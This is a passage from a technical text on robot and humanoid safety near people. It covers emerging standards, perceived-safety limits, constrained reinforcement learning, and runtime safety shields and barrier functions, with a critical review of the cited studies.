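The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft excludes workplaces open to the public, and a separate Part 2 will deal with installation. ISO had a working draft in June 2025 and a committee draft under consultation by June 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of parallel European work to January 2026. Automation World reported in July 2025 that the standard was expected to take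 up to four years to complete.

Manufacturers are already selling humanoid robots, but researchers still lack agreed tests for them. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection that more than 50,000 humanoids will ship in 2026. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, summarises an IEEE study group's report, which calls for new ways to test stability and falls. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with less attention to standards.

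On 23 November 2026, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) asked for public comment on humanoid robots at work. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the request contains eight questions and proposes no rules. NIOSH asks which hazards deserve the most attention, how the robots might affect workers' trust and workload, and which tests would show how safe the robots are under realistic conditions. Comments are due by 22 February 2027.

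ISO standards are voluntary, but machinery law is binding. Agility Robotics notes that the European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the Machinery Directive in early 2027. Unlike a directive, which each member state has to write into its own law, a regulation applies directly in all of them. The regulation will very probably take effect before ISO finishes its standard for balancing robots, in which case manufacturers will have to show that these robots comply with the regulation without using that standard.

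China is planning rules specific to humanoids. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline with a target date of 2028. 周 and 张 (2026), also writing for Xinhua, report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the industry ministry invited comments from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for mandatory national standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. A planned standard on ethical design would require the user's active confirmation before intimate physical interaction.

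### Limits drawn from people's judgements

An engineer can also base limits on how safe people feel. For example, the index from Pandey and colleagues has an exponent, ρ, that adjusts a motion's safety score to the person.

In their mock evacuation, each participant experienced six runs along an 11 m route. The robot drove itself at 0.3 m/s in two runs and at 0.75 m/s in two more. In the other two, an operator steered it remotely at 0.5 m/s without the participants' knowledge. After each run, participants rated their emotions, their safety and the robot's performance. The researchers found the value of ρ that best matched each person's index to their safety ratings during the robot's approach. On average, ρ was 0.29 for people playing casualties and 0.97 for bystanders.

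A person with a low ρ objects less to the robot being close, but may still feel unsafe. Casualties, whom the robot was coming to collect, objected less to a given distance than bystanders did, yet rated their overall safety lower, at 4.2 compared with 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

Pandey and colleagues tested six hypotheses and reported support for five:

- Participants in both roles perceived the robot as safe, and their overall ratings rose with the index.
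- People who felt calmer or more relaxed had higher index values. The correlation with feeling relaxed was 0.69 among casualties.
- People who thought the robot completed its task successfully also had higher values.
- The index differed between casualties and bystanders.
- The values formed four groups among casualties and five among bystanders, plus one outlier in each role.

The correlations do not show whether people relaxed because the robot seemed safe or judged it safe because they were already relaxed. Some groups had only two to four people, so another sample might divide into different groups.

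The researchers rejected the sixth hypothesis, that people would feel safer with repetition, because the casualties' index fell from 0.88 to 0.83 in the second run under the same conditions. But the casualties' own ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5. If each person had one ρ for both runs, as the method suggests, the index could change only if the robot's distance or speed changed. The ratings are better evidence of how people felt, and they indicate that casualties felt safer with repetition.

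An engineer could turn the index into a limit by requiring it to stay above, say, 0.5. With a closing speed of 0.75 m/s and an assumed braking limit of 1 m/s², the robot would have to stay 1.04 m from someone with the average casualty's ρ, 2.33 m from someone with the average bystander's, and 3.29 m from the most cautious bystander, whose ρ was 2.87. A single distance for everyone would therefore frighten some people or keep the robot needlessly far from others. But nobody has shown that personal limits like these make people feel safer. In the experiment, ρ stayed at 1 for every participant, and the researchers calculated the personal values afterwards. The participants were mainly students, with a mean age of 20.

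In *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022) base the robot's limits on people's reactions to its behaviour as a whole. They use a *shield*, a safety filter that restricts which actions the policy may choose, and adjustable parameters determine how cautious it is. An inner loop trains a policy under the current shield. An outer loop shows people examples of the resulting behaviour, collects their feedback and adjusts the shield before the next round of training.

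At the bench, one such parameter might be the smallest distance allowed between the gripper and the worker's face. Workers could watch recordings of handovers with a 20 cm limit and call them too close. The engineer would raise the limit, retrain the policy and show them new recordings, until the workers were satisfied or complained that the arm stayed too far away.

Marta and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lunar lander and, in two user studies, on a mobile robot that moves around people. They report that the method learned policies people perceived as safe and tolerated inconsistent feedback. Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* that the mobile robot was simulated, so the participants never stood in its path.

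Marta and colleagues chose perceived safety because formal methods assume that the surroundings behave as badly as possible, which can make a robot too cautious to be useful. But that assumption also protects people from rare events. If a policy causes a harmful contact once in 1,000 handovers, a worker who watches 20 handovers has about a 2% chance of seeing a harmful contact. The worker may well approve the policy, and the shield will then permit the motion that causes the contact.

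*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) reduces the number of judgements people have to give. People judge whole runs, and the method infers which states were unsafe. It requests a new judgement only when the robot does something unfamiliar. However, any danger that people fail to notice will still be missing from their judgements.

### When measured and felt safety disagree

Suppose a worker has grown used to the arm and is comfortable with it passing 0.5 m away at 1 m/s, but the calculation above requires 1.1 m. The arm should still keep the full 1.1 m, because the worker's comfort does not shorten its braking distance. The staged fire alarm also showed that people may rely on a machine that has just failed them.

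If a new worker is afraid of an arm that satisfies every physical limit, the arm should still slow down, keep farther away or take a more predictable path. The stricter of the physical and felt limits applies, so a person's judgement may rule out some physically safe actions but may never permit an unsafe one.

Angelopoulos and colleagues built this order into a shield. It first removes every action that would lead to an unsafe state. The user's preferred action then replaces the robot's choice only if it is safe and the robot estimates that it would serve the task at least as well. This second condition gives a fearful worker too little protection, because a slower motion nearly always scores worse on the task and would be rejected. The 26 participants chose routes around obstacles on a grid, such as clockwise or anticlockwise, so the study did not test preferences that come from fear.

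Sometimes no action can satisfy both limits and still complete the task. A worker who wants the arm to stay a metre away cannot take a bracket from its gripper, but the arm can leave the bracket on a tray and withdraw. A robot that has to carry an injured person cannot keep its distance. In that case the robot should set aside the comfort limit, with the person's consent if they can give it, but still obey the limits on force and energy.

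A worker's discomfort may also be a sign that the physical limit is wrong. Given the laboratory results for edged objects, a worker may be right to dislike a sharp bracket approaching at just under 0.25 m/s. The engineer should recheck the contact limit for that bracket before reassuring the worker.

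## Training with a limit on harm

A separation distance or force limit affects a policy only once training takes account of it. In constrained training, the engineer specifies the limit and the algorithm calculates the penalty for violating it, so the engineer does not have to guess the penalty.

The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It keeps the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of the ordinary version and adds one or more *costs*, each with a limit. A cost is a number that the robot records separately from reward. With a single cost, the formulation in Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), *Constrained Policy Optimization*, becomes

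$$ \max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d $$

Here c(s_t, a_t) is the cost at step t and d is the limit. For the handover arm, c might be 1 at steps when the gripper presses a worker's hand too hard, and 0 otherwise. A policy is *feasible* if it stays within the limit. The best policy is the feasible one with the highest return, so extra speed cannot make up for exceeding d.

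The formula discounts costs as well as rewards. With the discount factor of 0.99 used earlier, a harmful contact four seconds into a handover counts as only 0.67 of a contact, so a limit of 0.01 allows such contacts in 1.5% of handovers. An engineer who wants a limit of 1% should leave the cost undiscounted.

### Two policies and one limit

Suppose harm is more frequent in the earlier example of fast and slow bracket motions. The fast policy earns 10 per handover with an expected harm of 0.02, the slow policy earns 8 with no harm, and the limit is 0.01. If the arm moves fast with probability p and slowly otherwise, it earns an average of 8 + 2p with an expected harm of 0.02p. The limit allows p to reach 0.5, which gives an average reward of 9 and an expected harm of exactly 0.01.

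As before, no fixed penalty reliably produces this even split. The preferred policy now changes at a penalty of 100 per unit of cost, where both policies score 8 on the penalised objective.

### The Lagrangian method

The most widely used training method keeps the charge but adjusts it as training proceeds. The charge λ is called the *Lagrange multiplier*, and the objective is

$$ L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr), \qquad \lambda\ge 0 $$

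Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it, in a loop of four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average the recorded cost.
2. Subtract the limit d from that average.
3. Add the difference, multiplied by a step size α, to λ. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
4. Move the policy a small step towards higher reward minus λ times cost, and return to step 1.

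*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the limit. The penalty rises while the robot is over its limit and can fall once the robot is well under it.

In the example, let α be 1,000 and start λ at zero. The fast policy is 0.01 over the limit, so λ rises by 10 in each round and passes 100 in the eleventh. The slow policy then scores higher, harm drops to zero, and λ falls until the fast policy scores higher again. Over many rounds, each policy is used about half the time, and the average harm over training meets the limit. But the engineer installs only one policy, and if training stops on a fast round, that policy causes twice the permitted harm. A neural network shifts its probabilities gradually, but it can still swing between the two in the same way. A sensible precaution is to save several policies and test each on fresh episodes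 before choosing one.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this instability as a widely recognised problem, even with a single multiplier. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel borrowed a remedy from control engineering by making the multiplier also respond to the size of the current excess and to how quickly the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and reports less oscillation, though only in simulation.

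Because harmful contacts are rare, the algorithm can also move the multiplier λ in the wrong direction. A batch of 100 handovers under the fast policy has a 13% chance of containing no harmful contact. The algorithm then lowers λ, even though the policy's rate of harmful contact is twice the limit.

### Putting the limit into every update

The Lagrangian method raises the price only after it has measured a violation. *Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, applies the limit to each change of policy before making it. From episodes run under the current policy π_k, the algorithm predicts how a small change would affect reward and cost, then solves

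$$ \pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right]}{1-\gamma}\le d, \qquad \bar{D}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta $$

The *advantage* A is how much more reward an action brings than the current policy's actions bring on average in that state, and A_C is the same comparison for cost. Both averages in the problem are over states the current policy visits and actions the new policy would choose. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the current one, because the predictions become unreliable when the two differ too much. D̄ measures the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and δ is the largest difference allowed.

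Achiam and colleagues proved that the cost after an update is at most

$$ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} $$

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. This guarantee is weak for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.001, the bound allows 1.4 harmful contacts per handover, 140 times the limit in the example. Actual updates may do far better, but the bound could not justify training the arm beside a worker.

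To motivate CPO, Achiam and colleagues describe an industrial arm that learns to assemble a new product and could harm people working nearby. But their experiments used simulated walking robots, and Gu and colleagues cite CPO as one of many safe-learning methods that involve no human interaction.

A CPO update can also have no solution, for instance when the current policy is so far over the limit that no nearby policy meets it. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) avoids this by improving the reward first, then projecting the result back towards the policies that meet the limit.

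### Ending the episode at a violation

A simpler method ends the episode as soon as the robot breaks a limit, so the robot loses any later reward. If a harmful contact under the fast policy always happens before delivery and loses the full 10 points, the expected return is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, which is still higher than the slow policy's 8. Ending the episode is equivalent to a penalty of 10 per contact, but in this example the penalty must reach 100 before the slow policy does as well as the fast one.

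If the reward subtracts points for every second of delay, and touching the worker ends the episode, an arm that is far from finishing may lose fewer points by touching the worker than by carrying on.

Ending an episode early also distorts the record of harm, since a robot that stops at its first collision cannot have a second. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests a method for correcting the actions of already trained robots, therefore reports harm together with task completion and episode length.

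### A task made entirely of limits

Ishihara and colleagues went further with Constraints as Rewards, a method in which the engineer writes every requirement as a limit and sets the reward to zero. The multipliers then serve as the weights that an engineer would otherwise tune by hand. For the handover arm, "deliver quickly" might become "deliver within six seconds in 95% of handovers".

They tested the method on a robot with six telescopic legs that had to stand up from random poses. Five limits covered its final pose, falls, contact between body and floor, the speed of its hip joints and its final tilt. The new method succeeded with only the limits on final pose and falls, while none of the five ordinary reward functions they designed for comparison got the robot upright. They do not claim that every reward function would fail. Two existing methods, a Lagrangian one and one that converts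 violations into episode endings, also failed to learn the task when given limits instead of a reward.

The trained policy did not stay within every limit. Adding a joint speed limit of 2 radians per second reduced the average peak from 8.9 to 1.1. The limit on body contact was zero, but the contact rate was 0.6% with all five limits in force, compared with 0.5% when training did not account for contact. These are averages of ten runs, so the small difference may be chance. Using the policy, the physical robot stood up from all 19 poses tried.

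Engineers who adopt the method should check what each limit measures. Ishihara and colleagues provide a template for limiting the probability of an event during an episode, but it limits the average share of time steps in which the event occurs. Ignoring discounting, a 1% limit on contact in a 40-step handover allows an average of 0.4 steps of contact, so the arm could touch the worker for one step in 40% of handovers and still comply. The method's designers acknowledge that it suits tasks with a clear standard of "good enough" better than tasks such as walking as fast as possible.

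### What an average leaves open

A policy with a cost of 0.01 causes one harmful contact in 100 handovers on average, or five in a shift of 500 handovers. A real factory would need a much lower limit, and checking that a policy meets it would take many more episodes.

A policy can also meet the limit on average while putting all the risk on one person. Suppose two workers each take half the brackets, and the arm always moves fast for the first and slowly for the second. The cost is 0.01 and the policy is feasible, but the first worker faces a 2% risk at every handover and the second faces none. If the first worker takes brackets more quickly, so that moving fast earns more reward with that worker, training will favour this division. The engineer can set a separate limit for each worker, because the framework allows several costs. Even so, the training data contain nothing about a visitor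 who reaches into the workspace for the first time.

The limit usually doesn't apply during training either. If a Lagrangian run starts with a multiplier near zero, the robot at first pursues almost nothing but reward, and the penalty for harm rises only after the robot has done some. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of retraining typically makes safety a soft objective. Guaranteeing that each action is safe requires checking actions while the robot is running.

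An engineer can also limit something other than the average cost. The table shows three kinds of limit applied to the two earlier policies. In 1,000 handovers, one policy makes ten touches of one time step each, and the other makes one press that lasts ten time steps. Cost is the number of time steps of contact.

| | Average cost | Probability of any contact | Average cost of the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
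| Ten brief touches | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |
| One long press | 0.01 | 0.1% | 10 |

A limit on average cost doesn't distinguish between the two policies, while a limit on the probability of contact favours the long press. The last column shows the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average cost over the worst *x*% of episodes, for a chosen *x*. A limit on it favours the brief touches, but the choice of *x* matters, because over the worst 1% both policies average 1. For an arm near people, it makes sense to limit both the probability of contact and its severity. Estimating the tail takes many episodes, however, because 10,000 episodes contain only ten in the worst 0.1%.

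### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction, such as "find a bed", into robot actions. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied Lagrangian training to one of these models. The robot moved through simulated homes to find objects, pick them up, or both. Each unsafe event counted as 1 toward the limit on harm. There were five kinds: getting stuck or colliding in corners, hitting things it had seen earlier but could no longer see, damaging fragile items near its target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

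They compared the result with the same starting model trained on task reward alone, and with a version that subtracted safety costs from the reward. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of unsafe events per episode, in about 170 to 200 test homes per task:

| Task | Task reward only | Cost as a penalty | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
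| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Total cost over the three tasks was 83.58% lower than with training on task reward alone. In a further test, the adjustable multiplier achieved a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same limit. This is good evidence that constrained training can reduce unsafe events without sacrificing task performance.

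The limits were lenient. Zhang and colleagues set each one at 20% of the unsafe events per episode caused by the policy trained on task reward. For the hardest task, that allowed more than eight unsafe events per episode, which no household would accept. Training also caused many unsafe events in simulation. In the object-finding task, the rate usually fell below the limit of 2.3 per episode after about a million steps. Episodes lasted at most 600 steps, so that is at least 1,600 episodes and, at 2.3 per episode, nearly 4,000 unsafe events.

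The homes used in training mattered as much as the algorithm. Training the same method in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards raised unsafe events from 1.9 to 5.0 per episode and lowered success to 64.5%. This suggests that the handover arm will learn little from a limit on contact if the simulated worker never reaches in early or pulls back.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) criticises *SafeVLA* for applying the same penalty for harm everywhere, which can make a robot overly cautious even where there is no danger. *ShieldVLA* trains a second network to predict the smallest upcoming safety margin. Where the prediction is comfortably positive, training improves only task performance, and elsewhere it improves only safety. On five simulated benchmarks, unsafe cost was 21% to 74% lower than with *SafeVLA*. The share of episodes that reached the goal without any violation rose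 by 13 percentage points on average, but did not exceed 68% on any benchmark.

Their network is designed to find the worst moment ahead, but it averages over what might happen next. Suppose the margin is 1 if the worker's hand stays still and −5 if it moves into the arm's path, which it does once in 1,000 times. The average is 0.994, so the network would rate the action as safe.

*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the trial and error into a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would see after each action. One network estimates from the predicted images whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the chance of contact at each step. The measure of harm is the average chance of contact over the 16 riskiest steps. In simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles near the target, the robot completed 53.25% without a collision, compared with 45% for *SafeVLA*. With obstacles farther away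 but in the robot's path, the rates were 49.62% for *SafeDojo* and 49.50% for *SafeVLA*. On a physical arm, *SafeDojo* reached 70% across five tasks, in a modest number of trials.

Its multiplier still needed tuning by hand. The starting value mattered because training ran for only 20 to 100 updates. On one simulated task, starting values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 led to collision-free success rates of 38%, 58% and 26%. The chosen policy had a predicted cost of 0.101 against a limit of 0.2, but the researchers caution that this does not show that the robot meets the original limit in use.

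None of the three studies measured contact with a person. Their hazards are walls, furniture and household objects. In *SafeVLA*'s one physical demonstration, a two-armed robot picked up an object while avoiding obstacles, and *ShieldVLA* has yet to run on a physical robot. *SafeVLA* also counts every unsafe event equally, so an engineer who added people to its simulated homes would first have to change the weighting, or hitting a child's head would count the same as hitting a door.

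## Checking and correcting actions at run time

A policy that stays within its limit on harm over thousands of episodes can still choose a dangerous action at any moment. Engineers therefore add a safety filter that checks each action before it reaches the motors. The filter works even with a badly trained policy, as long as the engineers' assumptions about people, sensors and motors hold.

### The failsafe shield

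Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, designed a filter for robot arms that enforces speed and separation monitoring. The policy chooses a new target position five times a second. The shield checks the motion towards that target 250 times a second, in four steps:

1. Predict everywhere the person could be from now until the arm could come to rest.
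2. Plan the next 4 milliseconds of motion towards the target, and append a full stop.
3. Calculate the space the arm would sweep through in both parts of the plan, and check that it never overlaps the space the person could occupy.
4. If there is no overlap, execute the 4 milliseconds of motion and keep the stop in reserve. If there is an overlap, execute the stop from the last plan that passed.

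The prediction uses *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state a system could reach within given limits on its movement. The shield encloses each part of the body in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, and expands it at 2 m/s in all directions. After 0.2 seconds, the worker's hand could be anywhere within 40 cm of where it started. A forecast of the most likely movement would cover less space, but it would miss sudden movements, such as a worker grabbing at a falling bolt. Capsules are quick to test for overlap, and a complete check took 0.5 milliseconds on average on a laptop.

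Frequent checks also let the arm work closer to people. If the shield ran only when the policy chose a target, each check would have to cover 0.2 seconds of motion as well as the stop, and every capsule would grow by another 40 cm.

Hard braking also lets the arm keep moving for longer before the shield has to intervene. With the limits used in the simulation, a joint turning at 2 radians per second needs about 1.1 seconds to stop gently and about 0.23 seconds to stop as fast as the motors allow. A person moving at 2 m/s covers 2.3 m during the gentle stop and 0.45 m during the hard stop. The shield therefore uses the hard stop, although this makes each intervention abrupt.

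### Why the shield stays safe

The proof is by induction. It shows that the arm has a verified stop available at every check.

The arm starts at rest, so its first verified stop is simply to stay still. Suppose it has a verified stop at some later check. If the new plan passes, the arm executes the first 4 milliseconds of it and arrives exactly where the newly verified stop begins. If the new plan fails, the arm follows the old stop, which the shield verified against everything the person could do until the arm came to rest. Either way, the arm has a verified stop at the next check, and therefore at every check after that.

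This safety argument does not depend on the policy. An untrained network that proposes random targets is as safe as a trained one, so the arm can also use the shield during training.

The proof does depend on four assumptions:

- No part of the person moves faster than 2 m/s.
- The sensors locate every part of the body within a known error.
- The arm follows its planned path exactly.
- The arm starts from rest, and a stationary arm is safe.

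A hand moving at 3 m/s covers about 0.7 m during a 0.23-second stop and can end up more than 20 cm outside the predicted space. The proof also assumes that a stationary arm is safe, so a worker walking into the arm counts as safe. The same assumption rules out using this shield on a two-legged robot that falls when it stops.

Later versions of the shield tolerate inexact tracking. They need only upper bounds on how far the arm strays from its path and how late the position measurements arrive, and they enlarge the predicted spaces to allow for both.

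### The first simulation

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield on a simulated six-jointed arm mounted on a table. The simulated person replayed one motion-capture recording, in which somebody walks up to the table and uses a wrench. The researchers varied the recording's position by up to 20 cm in each direction and its start time by up to a second. They trained the same learning algorithm with and without the shield.

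When the targets were random, the unshielded arm had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes and the shielded arm had none. Both reached the target in about 65% of episodes, though the unshielded arm learned slightly faster. About 10% of the shielded arm's episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and about 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the target.

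In a second task, the person stood in the shortest path. The shielded arm learned to go around the person, but the unshielded arm never did. The unshielded arm hit the person in almost every episode in the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes after that. Collisions ended the episode, so the shield gave the arm more experience of the rest of the task. A large penalty for collisions did not help the unshielded arm.

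The simulation had no collisions, as the proof predicts for any simulated person who obeys its assumptions. It is therefore better evidence about learning than about safety near real people, because recorded movements do not react to the arm as real people do.

### Allowing slow contact

A shield that forbids all contact with a moving arm makes the arm wait whenever somebody works close to it. Thumm and colleagues reduced this waiting with the SARA shield (Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis), the framework behind the contact limits described earlier. It keeps the plan-and-stop structure but also allows a plan if the arm would be moving slowly enough at any possible contact.

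How slow depends on whether the arm could clamp the person. The shield rules out clamping against the table, for example, if any one of these is true:

- The body part cannot reach the table in the time considered.
- The gap between arm and table is wider than the body part.
- Every relevant point on the arm is moving away from the table.

The system makes similar checks for clamping between two parts of the arm. If two hands could be in the gap together, it adds their widths. Body widths come from a table of 95th-percentile measurements, so somebody has to tell the system when an unusually large person works beside the arm.

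Whether clamping is possible matters most for sharp objects. For a hand and an edged tool, the shield allows 0.02 J if clamping is possible and 0.375 J if it is not. The test robot had a reflected mass of about 4.3 kg at its contact point, so these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.10 m/s and 0.42 m/s. An arm carrying an edged bracket could therefore move about four times as fast through open space as towards the rim of the tray.

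To measure the gain in speed, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks at a bench for three minutes each. The tasks included stacking blocks, driving screws and assembling robot modules. The arm was switched off during the recordings. The researchers then simulated how far it would have moved under different safety methods, as a percentage of its progress at full speed with no protection. These are the results for a blunt gripper:

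| Method | Progress |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Failsafe shield with no contact allowed | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Full SARA shield | 92.6% |

Most of the improvement over the failsafe shield, 23 percentage points, comes from allowing slow contact. Distinguishing clamping from free contact adds another 10 points. People might have moved differently beside a working arm, but a trial on a physical arm gave similar figures, with 93.7% for the SARA shield and 55.9% when no contact was allowed.

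The researchers tested the contacts on instruments. For clamping, the arm pressed against a force sensor that imitated the stiffness of five body parts. They took five measurements for each body part with each of four tool shapes, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. They entered the position of the imitation body part by hand, so these tests did not check whether the system would find a real one.

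For free contact, the arm struck a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg, and the height of the swing showed how much energy the pendulum had received. With limits between 0.1 and 0.7 J, it never received more than the limit. At higher speeds it received much less, possibly because the collision was not perfectly elastic. Some of the arm's energy would then have gone into deforming the two surfaces. The height of the swing does not measure that energy, even though deformation of the body causes the injury when an arm hits a person.

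The energy limits also assume that people's own movements do not cause painful contact. ISO gives the effective mass of a hand as 0.6 kg, so a hand moving at 1.6 m/s carries 0.77 J, more than the 0.49 J that the shield allows for blunt contact with a hand. A worker who swings a hand into a slow gripper could therefore be hurt even though the arm stayed within its energy limit.

### Control barrier functions

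A control barrier function takes a different approach. It measures how much safety margin remains and limits how quickly the margin may shrink.

Suppose a robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from a person and can move only towards or away from them. If d is the distance between them, a suitable function is h = d − 0.5, which is positive when the robot is far enough away and zero at the limit. The filter requires

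$$ \frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha h $$

where the gain α determines how quickly the robot may use up its margin. At a distance of 0.8 m, h is 0.3 m. With α = 2 per second, the margin may shrink at 0.6 m/s. If the person stands still, the robot may therefore approach at 0.6 m/s. The permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer, so after one second at the maximum permitted speed it is 0.54 m away, and it never quite reaches 0.5 m.

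If the person approaches at 0.4 m/s, the robot may approach at only 0.2 m/s, because their combined speed may not exceed 0.6 m/s. If the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to retreat at 1 m/s. If it cannot move that fast, or there is a wall behind it, it has no permitted action.

When permitted actions exist, the filter usually executes the one closest to the policy's proposal. If the policy proposes 0.5 m/s and the limit is 0.2 m/s, the robot moves at 0.2 m/s. A proposal of 0.1 m/s passes unchanged.

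The gain must not require more braking than the motors can provide. A robot that approaches as fast as the filter allows brakes at α²h, or 1.2 m/s² in this example. With a gain of 5, it could approach at 1.5 m/s but would have to brake at 7.5 m/s², three times the handover arm's assumed limit. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, point out that these functions may require actions beyond the robot's physical limits. They add that engineers usually define the functions in continuous time, although a robot acts in steps. At ten steps a second, a gain of 12 would let the robot move 36 cm in one step and overshoot its 30 cm margin.

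The failsafe shield avoids the first problem because it plans only stops that the motors can perform. When a worker approaches quickly, the arm stops and waits, which meets the shield's definition of safety even if the worker then touches the arm. The barrier function must instead maintain the distance between them. If an engineer always assumed that the worker might approach at 1.6 m/s, the robot in the example would have to retreat whenever the worker came within 1.3 m.

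Barrier functions are hard to write by hand for a robot with many joints. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a trained network instead. Its filter searches near the proposed action for one that the network rates as safe, and switches to a fallback policy if it finds none. Such a filter is only as reliable as the network, which may be inaccurate in situations that were rare in training.

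### The proposed action and the executed action

A filter also changes what the policy learns. Suppose the policy proposes moving the bracket at 1 m/s, the filter reduces this to 0.3 m/s, and the worker takes the bracket. The training algorithm has to credit the success to one of the two speeds.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the *critic*, the network that predicts the return, on the executed action, because the robot never tried the proposed one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own choices, must store the proposed action. These algorithms compare how likely the old and new policies are to choose the stored action, and the old policy did not choose the executed speed of 0.3 m/s. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from another policy's behaviour, so they can store either action. An engineer should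 therefore check which kind of algorithm the robot uses before following either recommendation.

Storing the proposed action for training makes the filter part of the robot's environment. If the filter caps speed at 0.3 m/s, proposing 1 m/s has the same result as proposing 0.3 m/s, so the policy does not learn to prefer the slower speed. The policy works well with the filter but may be dangerous without it.

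Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this dependence on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. In their full method, the filter corrected actions during training, each episode began in a state from which the drone could stay safe, and the reward included a penalty for the size of each correction. They trained every version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The highest possible return was 250:

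| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the policy could barely fly the drone without the filter. A penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence on the filter on average, although results without the filter varied widely between training runs. Every policy still broke the safety limits without the filter. The drone trained without a filter also gained from breaking them, because the permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure of eight it had to follow.

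Filtering during training reduced the share of training steps that broke a limit from 82.8% to about 0.2%. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. Filtering also made each training step take about five times as long. For a physical drone, training used a more detailed simulator, and filtering made little difference to the time.

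*Turning Safety into Competence* uses the same filter in training and in deployment, so the policy learns to do the task without triggering unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) also trains its task policy through a filter and puts no safety term in the task reward. A robot trained this way must always run with a filter. If an engineer later replaces the filter with a stricter one, the policy will be subject to corrections that did not occur in training and will need new tests.

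### Abrupt motion

Filters can make a robot move jerkily. A policy that does not account for its filter may keep proposing the same blocked action, so the robot alternates between moving and stopping, which engineers call *chattering*. Training the policy with the filter reduces chattering. In the drone simulation, a measure of how sharply the commands changed fell from 16.4 to 7.5 with a penalty weight of 1, and to 3.0 with a weight of 100. A simple penalty for breaking the limits, without a filter in training, also reduced it, to 3.2. On the physical drone, this simple penalty gave smoother flight than any version trained with the filter.

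For a robot arm near people, the main problem is the emergency stop. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) presents a method meant to prevent situations that require one. Before the arm starts an action, the method checks the whole action followed by a stop, instead of only the first few milliseconds. If the check fails, the arm performs a substitute action instead. The failsafe shield still runs, so a poor substitute cannot make the arm unsafe.

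They compared two ways of replacing an action that fails the safety check. *Proactive replacement* draws random actions until one passes, and if none does, the arm executes a neutral action such as staying put. *Proactive projection* moves the target to a nearby point that the arm can reach safely. They also tried constrained training, which penalizes each emergency stop and scales the penalty with an adjustable multiplier.

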